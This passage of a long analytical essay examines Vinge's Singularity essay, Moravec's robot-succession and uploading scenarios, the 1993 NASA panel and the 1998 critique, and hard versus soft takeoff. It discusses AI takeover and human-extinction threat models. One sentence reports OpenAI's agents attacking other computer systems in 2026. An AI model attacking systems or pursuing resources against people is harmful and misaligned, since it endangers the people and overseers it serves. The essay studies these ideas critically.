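| Welfare | Its makers care about it only as far as it affects the work | It joined partly because it expected a better life |
| Freedom to leave | None | It can leave and take its memories with it |

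Links of the same speed could connect the minds in both columns, so Vinge is right that the two futures have a similar structure. But the worst case was frightening because somebody had narrowed the component to a single task and left it no way out, not because of that structure.

Each line of the table becomes harder to apply as the links get faster. Nobody can know beforehand what it is like to be part of a superhuman mind, so consent to joining one will never be very well informed. It may also not be very free, because if minds that merge can outcompete minds that don't, people may join just to stay competitive, much as Hans Moravec's uploaded humans strip themselves down to keep up. As for welfare, a mind designed to love its work may be as content as any volunteer.

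The freedom to leave raises the deepest difficulty. Somebody who joins a network for an afternoon can leave it, but after a thousand years of copying and merging, there may be no separate person left to leave. The network could assemble someone with the right memories and let them go, but this person might be new rather than the one who joined. A promise that members may leave at any time is therefore worth less the longer they stay. Vinge has a point if the merger is complete and permanent, because no individual remains who could be asked whether they are there willingly.

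Even then, parts of ethics would still apply. A merged mind could suffer, and its suffering would be bad whether or not anyone could say how many people were suffering. But ideas that depend on tracking separate people over time, such as punishment, would be hard to apply. If a murderer had merged with a thousand innocent minds, no court could punish him without punishing them too. Promises and property would raise similar problems, and so would fairness, since it is hard to share things equally among people whose number keeps changing.

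Vinge also overstates what the old frame assumes. No human mind has ever been immutable, and ordinary morality already has to deal with children who will grow up and old people who no longer remember their families. Parfit proposes to extend morality to the changing self. He describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that this may cause him great suffering in fifty years. Since the boy feels little connection with the man he will become, Parfit thinks we should criticize him for wronging that man instead of calling him irrational. He argues that if it would be wrong to treat someone else in a certain way, it is also wrong to treat one's own future self that way. Someone about to become superhuman could apply the same rule to every mind they might become.

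Vinge soon departs from his own conclusion. He says the new era will feel strange however "benignly" it comes about, but calling something benign already judges it good. Within a few lines he adds that some notions of ethics would still apply, and he sees a first glimmer of them in the Meta-Golden Rule. He also offers the comfort that "much of what we value (knowledge, memory, thought) need never be lost." These are all things people have, and he doesn't promise that the people themselves will still be there.

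### Bacteria and corporations

Vinge later made this prospect sound more attractive in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), the convention essay that offers bacteria and corporations as models for the Post-Human era.

He begins by saying that most people find evolution horrible because one creature succeeds at another's expense and the loser dies without offspring. He thinks animals make the process look worse than it has to be, because they have such a strong sense of the boundary between the self and everything else. Bacteria, which swap genes even with very different types, hardly have such a boundary. He compares the whole bacterial kingdom to a library of four billion years of solutions, some of them in "very musty, unlit corners". Doctors encounter these solutions whenever bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic.

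His other model is the business corporation, whose knowledge can likewise outlast its failure. Very few participants in this kind of competition die. Unlike bacteria, corporations vary enormously in size, and they can grow or shrink while continuing to function.

Vinge then imagines a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. A node would have a definite identity only while a slow link separated it from the rest, and these separations would keep changing. Competition in such a network would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate."

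Both models are better at showing how knowledge can outlast a defeat than how anyone survives one. The bacterium that loses usually dies, and only some of its genes carry on. When a firm goes bankrupt, its employees survive because they were always separate people, but the firm does not. If a post-human self is like the employee, then it is an ordinary separate person and nothing about the self has changed. If it is like the firm, as Vinge seems to mean when he writes about selves that grow and shrink, then bankruptcy is its death, however well its former competitors use its ideas.

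Parfit's view partly resolves the problem for Vinge. If connectedness is what matters, a loser whose memories and aims live on inside the winner has kept some of what makes survival worth having. How much it has kept would depend on whether its memories still shape what the winner wants, which would be a kind of continued life, or are merely stored, like an unread book.

Vinge calls this world frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, which for most people is "the bedrock of our existence". He claims only that it need not mean "cold extinction", and that it may even be the transcendence that many kinds of philosopher have dreamed of. In 1998 he warned that the scenarios in his replies were not consistent with one another, so the 1996 essay is better taken as one possibility than as a correction of the 1993 one. He returned to the subject in 2012 with a talk at Singularity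 University called *Group Minds*, according to the list of nonfiction on his website.

Some of the bacteria are also a precedent for people who would rather not join. Vinge writes that almost two billion years ago, oxygen poisoned the air for bacteria that could not live with it and drove them from the open surface of the Earth. Their descendants are still alive, many of them in mud and in the guts of animals, and he counts their survival as evidence that little is ever lost.

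## Hans Moravec and the first audience, March 1993

Hans Moravec, another keynote speaker at the NASA symposium, gave a more cheerful account of how humans might disappear. Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Vinge cited his book *Mind Children* (1988) for both the steady improvement in computer hardware and the estimate of when machines would match the brain's computing power.

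The NASA proceedings contain two texts by Moravec, neither written in reply to Vinge. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), an earlier printing of his featured talk, appeared in the program of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology. He wrote the other text, "Pigs in Cyberspace", in May 1992 for a talk to librarians. A reader posted it online that October as *Hans Moravec's Speech* (Asbahr, 1992). Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993) was also published in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of human enhancement, in the month of the symposium.

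### Robots as children

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec compared the nerve cells of the human retina with programs that let robots see. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do the retina's work, and ten trillion to do the whole brain's. He thought the average computer of the day was about a million times less capable than a person at seeing, moving and common sense. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate computers would close the gap in forty years.

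Moravec expected robots to repeat animal evolution. Robots built between about 2000 and 2010 would have the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". In the next decade they would learn from signals of pain and pleasure, as small mammals do, so a robot that kept banging its elbow while making beef Stroganoff would start using its other arm. In the 2020s they would rehearse the recipe in simulation first, and might be as smart as monkeys. In the 2030s engineers would combine them with reasoning programs, giving them most of a person's abilities.

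Moravec writes that after 2050, later generations of machines could do every essential job, including running the companies. Industry would move into space and pay to keep the Earth as a nature preserve. "Meek humans would inherit the earth," he writes, while the machines expanded everywhere else.

This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks human beings have two kinds of heredity: biological, which passes through DNA, and cultural, which passes from mind to mind by example, language, books and, lately, machines. He says the cultural part already contains far more information and could exist by itself once there were fully intelligent robots. Such robots would be the children of human minds, and human biology would be safe "in libraries at least".

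The comparison of quantities may be right, but it doesn't settle which part matters. A novelist's books may well contain more information than her genes, yet nobody thinks she is still alive because her books are in print. Moravec's robots can comfort someone who cares about culture, but they would not preserve the people who carry it.

In his abstract, Moravec says that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view". Both of these views are favorable, whereas Vinge, who also looked at the same future from two angles, saw a nightmare from one of them.

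He admits that some people will find it disappointing to spend their lives on the preserve while their machine children explain great discoveries to them in baby talk. For anyone who would rather join in, he describes an operation. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and reads the top few millimeters of the brain, and a computer simulates that layer. The patient, awake throughout, compares the simulation with the original and approves it. The surgeon then removes the layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty. The old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new body with a mind that has a speed control.

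To a patient thinking at 10,000 times normal speed, a friend's three-second sentence would seem to last more than eight hours. So the patient adjusts the mind to take longer to get bored, then adds memory. Soon the friends complain that the patient has become more like the machines, and Moravec concludes, "That's life."

### Shedding the body

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, takes the same patient much further. His argument has eight steps:

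1. Robots spread through space, since human bodies are badly adapted to it.
2. As unused territory runs short, they compete by making better use of the matter they have. Eventually every piece of it stores or computes something useful, and the inhabited universe is a "cyberspace".
3. People meanwhile spend more and more of their time in remote or simulated bodies. As their brains wear out, they replace them bit by bit with electronics, until their minds run entirely on machines. Moravec calls this downloading.
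4. A downloaded human mind still needs a simulated body.
5. It has to pay for that body in a market where memory and computing time are the necessities of life.
6. To save money, it gives up the simulated body and the parts of itself that interpret the senses, and keeps only the details it would have noticed.
7. It is still at a disadvantage against the AIs, so it buys programs from them to replace its innermost mental processes.
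8. What remains is a bodiless mind, wonderful in its clarity and breadth, that "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

The trouble starts with the fourth step, which Moravec supports with sensory deprivation experiments. People who float in a dark, silent tank start to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and he concludes that a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body to stay sane. An AI doesn't need this illusion; a chess program works directly on positions without ever having seen a chessboard or an opponent's stare. A downloaded person would have to turn every piece of data into something familiar, such as a book or a gold coin, and then back into a thought. Moravec compares this person to a diver in a heavy suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

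He also works out how many people such a cyberspace could hold.

| Quantity | Moravec's figures |
|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | 10⁵⁶ |
| Atoms needed to store one bit | 100 |
| Storage in the solar system | 10⁵⁴ bits |
| One human mind | 10¹⁵ bits |
| One human with simulated body and surroundings | 10¹⁸ bits |
| A city of a million such people | 10²⁴ bits |
| Cities the solar system could hold | 10³⁰ |

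That is 100 million cities for every star in the visible universe. Moravec then multiplies by 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies to get 10⁵¹ cities. The correct product is 10⁵², but the error doesn't affect his argument. He considers a hundred atoms per bit cautious because the physicist Jacob Bekenstein calculated an ultimate limit of about a megabyte per hydrogen atom.

He counts only storage, however. Nearly all the atoms in the solar system are in the Sun, which the cities would presumably use for power. The planets contain about a thousandth of the total, but even that would be enough for 10²⁷ cities.

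The most important difference in the table is between the storage needed for the mind (10¹⁵) and for the body and its surroundings (10¹⁸), which is a thousand times as much. If storage costs money, a downloaded person who wants a body and surroundings pays a thousand times as much for it as one who doesn't.

Moravec doesn't explain why anyone would have to economize in a solar system with room for 10³⁶ people, but growth could be the reason. Ten billion people would fill that space after doubling only about 86 times, and software is easy to copy. If they doubled every year, they would run out of room within a century, and giving up their bodies would add about ten years. Unless somebody limited the copying, abundance would only delay the competition.

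The pressure also applies only to people who must earn a living. A person who owned some computing space outright, or whom the law protected, could keep a simulated body indefinitely and fall behind. Moravec allows for a few who make a living from "human-flavored art", but he doesn't consider owners or pensioners in this text.

People gradually replace parts of themselves at two points in his story, and he judges the results differently. He says that a person's thoughts and awareness continue when electronics take over from failing brain cells, but that the person stops being human when purchased programs later take over from mental processes. The difference is that the electronics do the same work as the cells, while the programs do something else. Gradualness and consent can't be what makes the earlier change harmless, because both changes have them. He doesn't say whether the mind at the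 end is still the same person, only that it isn't human.

### Minds that replay history

The minds in Moravec's cyberspace think about people roughly as often as people think about bacteria. But people occasionally look at a single bacterium through a microscope, and a great mind might likewise recall an event from the human past. If it recalled a woman's body, thoughts and feelings in enough detail, he says, she would be as alive in that recollection as anywhere. This would take only a tiny part of such minds' energy, so they would eventually replay all of human history many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic improvements.

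Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived. By Moravec's own figures, storing each of them with their surroundings would take 10¹⁸ bits, for a total of 10²⁹ bits, or one part in 10²⁵ of the storage in the solar system.

He adds that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of these replays. If later minds replayed an afternoon 999 times, and each replay felt exactly like the original, only one in a thousand of the people experiencing that afternoon would be in the real one. This argument works only if advanced minds would bother to run the replays and a person in a simulation is conscious, and Moravec defends neither assumption. Nick Bostrom published a more careful argument of this kind in 2003, which allows that advanced civilizations might hardly ever run such simulations.

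This is a peculiar hope for survival, because the people in the replay would owe their existence to someone else's passing curiosity and would go through all their suffering again, from toothaches to massacres. Moravec seems untroubled by this too. He says that nobody can tell from the inside whether they are in a replay, so "we can only wallow in the scenery."

### Two stages of one process

Vinge treated human extinction and human transformation as different possible outcomes of the Singularity, and he hoped that choosing the right route to it might make the better outcome more likely. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", humanity disappears because of its transformation. People become superhuman in order to compete, and in doing so they stop being human. No machine kills them, and they buy each change because they want it.

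In Moravec's account, a person passes into a superhuman form that keeps changing until little of the original person is left. This is neither physical extinction nor the transcendence Vinge hoped for. Vinge reached a similar doubt by asking what would happen to a self that kept growing. Moravec bases his version on the cost of memory, which makes it easier to dispute because people can change who pays for memory.

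Vinge and Moravec also used competition differently. Vinge used it to explain why nobody could stop superhuman minds from arriving, and said less about its effects afterward, while Moravec expected it to continue indefinitely among the machines. They also disagreed about speed. Vinge thought the decisive change might take hours, but Moravec's timetable had a new generation of robots every ten years, so a person could live through the whole transition and have time to decide at each stage.

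Charles Platt, whose complaint about thirty-year predictions had led Vinge to give dates, later profiled Moravec in *Superhumanism* (1995). According to an abstract of the profile, Moravec considered the succession desirable as well as inevitable, because the robots would keep values they got from their makers and preserve humanity by simulating its civilization in great detail. "Pigs in Cyberspace" gives much less assurance of this preservation, since it attributes such simulations to idle curiosity.

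### What the workshops discussed

The attendance list in the NASA proceedings has about 75 names, most of them staff and contractors of NASA's Lewis Research Center. They had chosen to spend two days on speculative technology, so they don't represent the public, or even engineers in general. Only part of what they said survives, in short notes on the workshops and a transcript of one panel. About six people came to one workshop and eleven to another, but the notes on Vinge's and Moravec's sessions don't record attendance.

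Vinge's workshop was on the first day. Tim Sarver-Verhey of NASA Lewis took half a page of notes, which don't mention extinction or survival. Rob Fisher, who used computers to design enormous sculptures, talked with Vinge about machines as partners for artists, which Fisher saw as an agreeable way to approach the Singularity. The group then discussed public access to the Internet. Both subjects come from Vinge's list of projects for amplifying human intelligence, the mildest part of his essay. Sarver-Verhey may have left out darker remarks, but his notes suggest that the group preferred to talk about tools.

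Moravec's workshop the next day took up the question in Vinge's subtitle. Marc Millis, a NASA engineer who took the notes, used Vinge's phrase "Technological Singularity" for the point at which machines outthink their makers, and gave 2030 to 2050 as the predicted date. He then asked whether humanity would survive or people would become "mere pets or mere livestock".

According to these notes, Moravec described a bargain in which the machines get all the Earth's matter, including human bodies, and people get a better, synthetic environment to live in as downloaded minds. This conflicts with "The Universal Robot", where the Earth is a preserve. Moravec also suggested that pockets of humanity might survive in a universe that machines dominate, like the Muppets' "Pigs in Space", a comparison that explains his title.

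The audience attacked his assumption that the machines would go on competing. Moravec thought they would inherit the drive from their origins, because people would have built them to dominate a market. Millis recorded several doubts:

- Minds beyond human comprehension might not keep an animal's instincts, and minds that were practically immortal might not need an instinct for survival.
- A collective mind might get bogged down in its own internal communication, as a bureaucracy does.
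- Machines able to please themselves at will might become addicted to it and do no harm to anyone else.

The last of these is probably the best objection, because it doesn't require the machines to be wise or kind. But it has to be true of nearly all of them. If 999 machines sat in bliss and one kept expanding, that one would end up with most of the territory. The same reply works against the point about immortality, but less well against the one about bureaucracy, since a limit on how large any mind can usefully grow would also apply to the expanding machine.

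Somebody also asked whether murder would be the same crime if the victim had a backup copy. Millis thought the discussion had given everyone a better look at what it means to be human.

### The panel

Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, moderated a closing panel in which the four keynote speakers took written questions from the audience. Besides Vinge and Moravec, the speakers were Myron Krueger, a virtual reality pioneer, and Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist who explored lakes in Antarctica with a remote-controlled underwater vehicle.

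Landis asked what purpose in life computers smarter than people would have. "Competing against each other," Moravec answered, according to the NASA transcript. Vinge pointed out that Moravec hadn't said they would compete against us. Moravec agreed that people would be "out of the game". Fully automated companies would pay taxes, the taxes would support everybody, and humans would be retired. This future is kinder than the one in "Pigs in Cyberspace", where downloaded people have to earn their living and no pension is mentioned. But Moravec didn't explain why companies that no longer needed people would keep paying to support them.

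Krueger doubted that machines would compete, since they have no drive to reproduce. He suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless somebody programmed them otherwise. Moravec replied that the drive was unnecessary, because as long as companies varied, even at random, those that expanded most would end up dominant. Vinge took a middle position. He expected the first successful robots to be competitive because their makers would want them to be, but he said that competition need not look the way animals expect. He gave the example of bacteria, which share genes and so share success, and he used it again in a convention essay three years later.

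The panel also disagreed about what a higher intelligence is. Moravec said that a mind like a human one but faster would be smarter, because it could handle bigger problems in the same time, and Krueger added that people already measure intelligence by speed. Landis objected that relativity would have been just as impressive if Einstein had needed fifty years to discover it. Moravec's view leaves no room for Vinge's strong superhumanity, which is a difference in kind, but the transcript has no reply from Vinge. An audience member came closest to Vinge's view, saying that people could no more conceive of a greater intelligence than a rose bush can understand the deer that is eating it.

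Landis had also asked how anyone could design something more intelligent than themselves. Vinge thought "design" was too strong a word. Programmers would let their tools generate partial solutions, keep those that worked, and repeat the process. In the end they would not understand what they had made, any more than parents understand their children. Moravec said robotics was already heading that way. Older vision programs had a few settings that people adjusted by hand, while the best new ones had several thousand, which another program adjusted automatically. Neither man concluded that people might find it hard to control something made this way.

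Someone in the audience then asked how people would recognize a higher intelligence, and what they would do when they did. Krueger replied, "We would kill it."

He didn't elaborate, and the transcript doesn't show his tone, so it may have been a joke. Taken seriously, it is the only suggestion in the discussion that humans might do the exterminating. It assumes that people would notice in time and still have the power to act, and Vinge denies both in his essay. Moravec's reply shows another difficulty. He said that such a mind would "beat the pants off of us", for instance in business. A company whose machine was beating every competitor would have little reason to want to destroy it.

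Near the end, Landis asked how to get new technology adopted, or in his words, "from where we are to where we want to be". Krueger and Moravec talked for a while about research funding. Stoker then asked where they did want to be, and whether it was where they would end up if they built machines within fifty years that put people out of business.

A short poem at the front of the proceedings, signed GL and probably by Landis, ends with humans evolving "toward what we chose to be", whereas Stoker was asking whether anyone had made that choice.

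Krueger answered that people would always invent new tasks for themselves. He added that "there is a competition to get to this place you don't want to go", and began a sentence about what happens to those who don't get there first. This is Vinge's argument that the Singularity is unavoidable. Accepting it means accepting Stoker's point, since it explains why people would end up somewhere they didn't want to be. When she said that they were heading for a collision, Krueger replied that people had long ago accepted, without much distress, that oxen were stronger and calculators were better at arithmetic. Moravec thought that humans were better suited to life in tribes of about 200, and that robots would let them live like hunter-gatherers again.

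Stoker asked whether hunter-gatherers really had much free time, and Krueger and Landis told her that some did. She then asked what people would do with infinite free time if machines were more intelligent than they were in everything. Moravec replied that they "just become part of landscape."

The men had answered a question about jobs and leisure. Stoker's examples were about work too, but oxen and calculators are a poor answer to her last question, because people stayed in control of both by being cleverer. Nobody asked who would make the decisions once people were no longer cleverer than the machines, or whether the machines would leave their makers alone.

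Vinge, whose paper was subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era," said nothing during this exchange. Landis closed by asking each speaker to wish for one technology. Moravec wanted time travel, because it would speed up computing, and Krueger wanted time itself to go faster. Stoker wished for a phone booth that could send her anywhere for a quarter. Vinge wanted a cheap way to get heavy loads into low Earth orbit, which he admitted had little to do with the discussion.

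## Whether the post-human era can be foreseen at all

Fearing extinction after the Singularity and hoping for transcendence both require some idea of what the Post-Human era will be like, and Vinge seems to deny that anyone can have one. Vinge writes in the 1993 essay that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even their most diligent extrapolations ended in "the unknowable". Yet Vinge dreads the era, looks forward to it, and thinks that one way of approaching it is safer than another, and people have no grounds for any of these attitudes if they can know nothing about it.

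Vinge's forecasts about the Post-Human era contradict his claim that it is unknowable only if he means that claim literally. Taken literally, it means that nobody can know anything about the era, so no forecast about it deserves more trust than its opposite. A weaker version is that forecasting becomes much harder than it used to be, because minds greater than human ones will make the important decisions, but some forecasts are still better than others.

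### How much Vinge needs to know

The difference matters most to someone trying to influence the outcome. Suppose a government can fund research into either AI or IA and wants whichever is less likely to end in extinction. If the strong claim is true, it might as well flip a coin. If only the weak claim is true, a little foresight could still help. An adviser who picked the safer option 55 times in 100 would be worth having, provided that her mistakes were no worse than the coin's.

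Under the strong claim, people have one other choice, which is to stay out. Someone content with the present could refuse to exchange it for a future nobody knew anything about. But Vinge thinks the Singularity is unavoidable, so in his view people could at most delay the exchange.

The main passages of the essay call for different amounts of knowledge.

| Passage in the essay | What Vinge would have to know |
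|---|---|
| Writers feel "an opaque wall" | Nothing |
| Extinction is "one possibility" | Only that nobody can rule it out |
| A superhuman mind would probably have "very competent components" | Roughly how such minds are organized |
| People can make things happen in ways "less inimical than others" | That some starting points tend to lead to better results |
| Humans become their own successors | That this is possible, and good for the people it happens to |

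Someone who knew nothing about the post-human era could still say that extinction and paradise are both possible, but knowing only that doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Everything below that line in the table needs the weak claim. Even the wall may not need the strong one, because Vinge was describing a problem for novelists, who have to know what their characters want and how they talk to each other. A government needs to know much less to choose the less dangerous project.

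Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge expects that we can know something about the post-human era. He says that "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and he states without hedging that this world "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking". He was less careful outside the essay. Michael Nielsen quoted him as saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", and his critics attacked this version in 1998.

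### The critics of 1998

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Hanson had also invited Good, Stent, Dyson, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec, all of whom Vinge had drawn on in 1993, but none of them is among the 13. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments under the same title in a collection of transhumanist writing.

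Nick Bostrom complained that people used the word "singularity" for at least three different things, which he called Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Unpredictability could be false even if the other two came true. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition. He argued that anyone convinced that knowledge of the Post-Human era "cannot be had" would have no reason to aim for a good outcome, since they could not anticipate the results of their actions.

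He then forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent ones competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behavior. His most ambitious forecast, the "track hypothesis", starts from his view that a superintelligence will share its makers' values unless they make a serious mistake, and will have the technology to remake the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first one. For each value, some arrangement of matter would maximize it, and the world would move along a track toward one of these arrangements and stay there.

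This would reduce an unlimited number of futures to a short list, but only if one set of values wins and never changes, and if the makers do not blunder. A blunder could lead to a future that nobody had thought to list.

Bostrom also conceded that people might not learn much from knowing the track. Even if they knew the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible, they might be unable to calculate what such a universe would look like, and they could not imagine how the pleasure would feel. He accepted that posthumans might in this sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, though he thought people could still predict much of what posthumans did.

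Anders Sandberg, whom Damien Broderick quoted at length, sorted the meanings of "singularity" differently:

- The Transcension: people change into something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point: progress stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon: a date after which people today can't predict or understand much of what happens.

The Wall concerns only what observers know, so it could arrive without anything godlike beyond it. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it is so overwhelming. He said many discussions of it stop at "we cannot predict anything", much as religious believers stop at "It is the Will of God". People who see it as destiny also tend to feel helpless.

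His comparison shows that the unknowability claim discourages the people who most want to become superhuman from asking what it would be like, though they have the most reason to ask. It doesn't show that the claim is false, since a claim can discourage questions and still be true.

Hanson had met this refusal before he organized the exchange. In *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the same list that July, he told two other members that knowing nothing about a subject now was no reason to refuse to study it. He offered his own paper on interstellar colonization as a mathematical prediction of Post-Human behavior. Dan Clemmensen (1998) replied under the same heading that the paper was well reasoned but rested on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it.

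Clemmensen was right about the assumptions, but every forecast makes some. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, suggested handling them by listing the questions on which the scenarios disagree, giving each question an axis, and seeing which combinations of answers nobody had explored. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 combinations, and a forecast that held in most of them would deserve more confidence than one that held in three.

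In his own commentary, Hanson criticized Vinge's goldfish comparison, which puts minds on a single ladder where no creature can understand one that stands much higher. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans, he argued, have general language and can reason about things quite unlike themselves. He added that even very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail, and that a group can understand what none of its members does. He saw only the ordinary "fog of possibilities" in the future, not the wall that Vinge saw. He called the word "unknowable" a mental block, said that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyze the Post-Human era, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

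This is a good argument against permanent incomprehension, but people can understand something once it is explained without having been able to foresee it. A beginner at chess can follow a grandmaster's move after a commentator explains it and still have no idea what the next one will be. A superhuman mind might not explain itself, or it might act long before humans had learned much from its explanations.

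Hal Finney, a programmer, made the comparison with animals more useful in a post on the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that insects can predict people in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly doesn't know what a collector wants, but it flies away from large moving animals, and that often saves it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches benefit greatly from people. People might likewise get some simple and important things right about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

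But insects owe this success to evolution, which corrected their behavior by killing enormous numbers of them. People facing the first superhuman mind would have had no such correction. An insect's model also covers only familiar dangers, such as a hand or a net, and fails against a farmer who drains the marsh.

Porter closed the discussion with a joke. He said he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, and that superintelligences would indeed be incomprehensible. If the strong claim is right and the post-human era cannot be foreseen at all, his method is as good as any other.

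### What Vinge conceded

Vinge noticed that most people in his earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas the commentators mostly accepted that and doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He separated his claim into a mild form and a strong form. He still considered the mild form "very credible", that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than progress in the past. His intuition still favored the strong form, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson.

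Vinge gave some reasons for the intuition that superhuman minds are unknowable, then apologized because several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. This defense is awkward because the more fully someone can describe a superhuman mind, the weaker the case for calling it unknowable, yet without any description it is hard to say why people could not understand it.

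Vinge added that a "more level-headed view of superhumanity", similar to Hanson's, had seemed more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. His example was a superhuman whose conscious part is no greater than a human intellect. He also said he had liked the word "singularity" because, in mathematics and physics, it marks a point where a simple model stops working and people need a more complicated one. This analogy supports only the weak claim, because when physicists find that a theory breaks down somewhere, they look for a better one.

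Vinge opened his replies by reducing his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and it would bring progress that is "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This mostly satisfied his sharpest critic, Hanson (1998), who concluded in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, summarized a later talk of Vinge's as describing a transformation so profound that its other side is "unknowable", though that word may be Brand's.

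### Hard and soft takeoff

After setting aside the question of unknowability, Hanson saw timing as the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that in a billion years their descendants might build superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to picture now. Vinge expected the same thing within a few decades, followed by a transformation lasting perhaps a few years. Hanson called this a radical claim that few people would endorse, and wanted an argument for it.

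Vinge wrote to the list on 16 September. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998) he repeated his two points and left the form of the Post-Human environment completely open. He said he liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. His categories for planning were no Singularity (or none that anyone recognizes), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. By his later definitions a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one takes decades or more. He also listed the possibilities in order of likelihood, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

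1. A very hard takeoff, in a system spread across a great many small linked processors.
2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into one global organism.

Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff, and recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference saying that the takeoff had happened centuries ago. He thought amplification might develop slowly and then explode. So the future he considered most likely was also the one he thought hardest to plan for. Hanson replied in frustration that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about how fast things would change but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

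Vinge expected rapid progress because, as his essay argues by analogy, people outpace natural selection by testing solutions in their heads, and machines would outpace people by testing them faster. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and he saw two problems with it. Progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and over the last century computers had become far faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference. Hanson answered that even then, an economy driven by computing power might double every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. At that rate the economy would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is astonishing by ordinary standards but still a fairly soft takeoff.

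In a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky, computing power becomes infinite four years after computers match human researchers. The model supposes that these computers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to four years.

The model assumes that each doubling takes no more work than the last. If each one took twice as much work as the one before, the faster researchers would only keep pace, and every doubling would still take two years. Hanson thought the historical record counted against the model, since the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration, and that it left out improvements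 in the quality of thought, which he considered more important than speed.

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, thought the outside world would slow progress even for a very fast mind. Such a mind would have to wait for the results of experiments. To change the world, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, all working at their own pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge hoped for a slow transition but expected a very fast one.

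A soft takeoff would remove the pressure that makes an arms race deadly and make the future easier to foresee. People could make a forecast about slightly superhuman minds, see where it failed, and make a better one about the next generation. They did this on a small scale when they studied what had gone wrong after OpenAI's agents attacked other computer systems in 2026. In a hard takeoff, they might have no chance to correct a failed forecast.

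This may be why Vinge told Hanson that speculating about superhumans is fun, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". Before a hard takeoff, nobody would have been able to test such speculation, so most of it would probably be wrong, even though everything would depend on what people had worked out by then.

### What people can still foresee

On the weak claim, it is reasonable to think about both extinction and transcendence, but extinction is easier to foresee. People know what they need to stay alive, so they can work out what would happen if something took most of the sunlight, even without knowing why it did so.

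The best-known recent argument about superhuman AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their 2025 book, relies on this kind of foresight. They predict that everyone will die, without claiming to know what a superhuman AI would want, because almost any goal would give it a use for the resources people need to live. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a strong program can't predict its moves but can be nearly certain of losing. Yudkowsky once thought such foresight impossible. In 1998 he asked what life would be like after the Singularity and answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

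Chess is an easier case because everybody knows that the program is trying to win. Clemmensen's complaint about unsupported assumptions therefore applies to Yudkowsky and Soares too, though less than it did to Hanson. Their whole forecast depends on an assumption about the machine's motives, but they need only one, that it won't care enough about people to spare them.

Nielsen is less confident that anyone can make such forecasts yet. In 1998 he thought physics and computer science could at least rule some things out. No mind will send signals faster than light, for example, and some computing problems can't be solved by any machine. He admitted that limits like these were arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics. In 2025 he compared the field with early climate science. This is a hopeful version of the weak claim,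 since climate scientists did eventually develop good models. But they needed decades, and only a soft takeoff would allow that much time.

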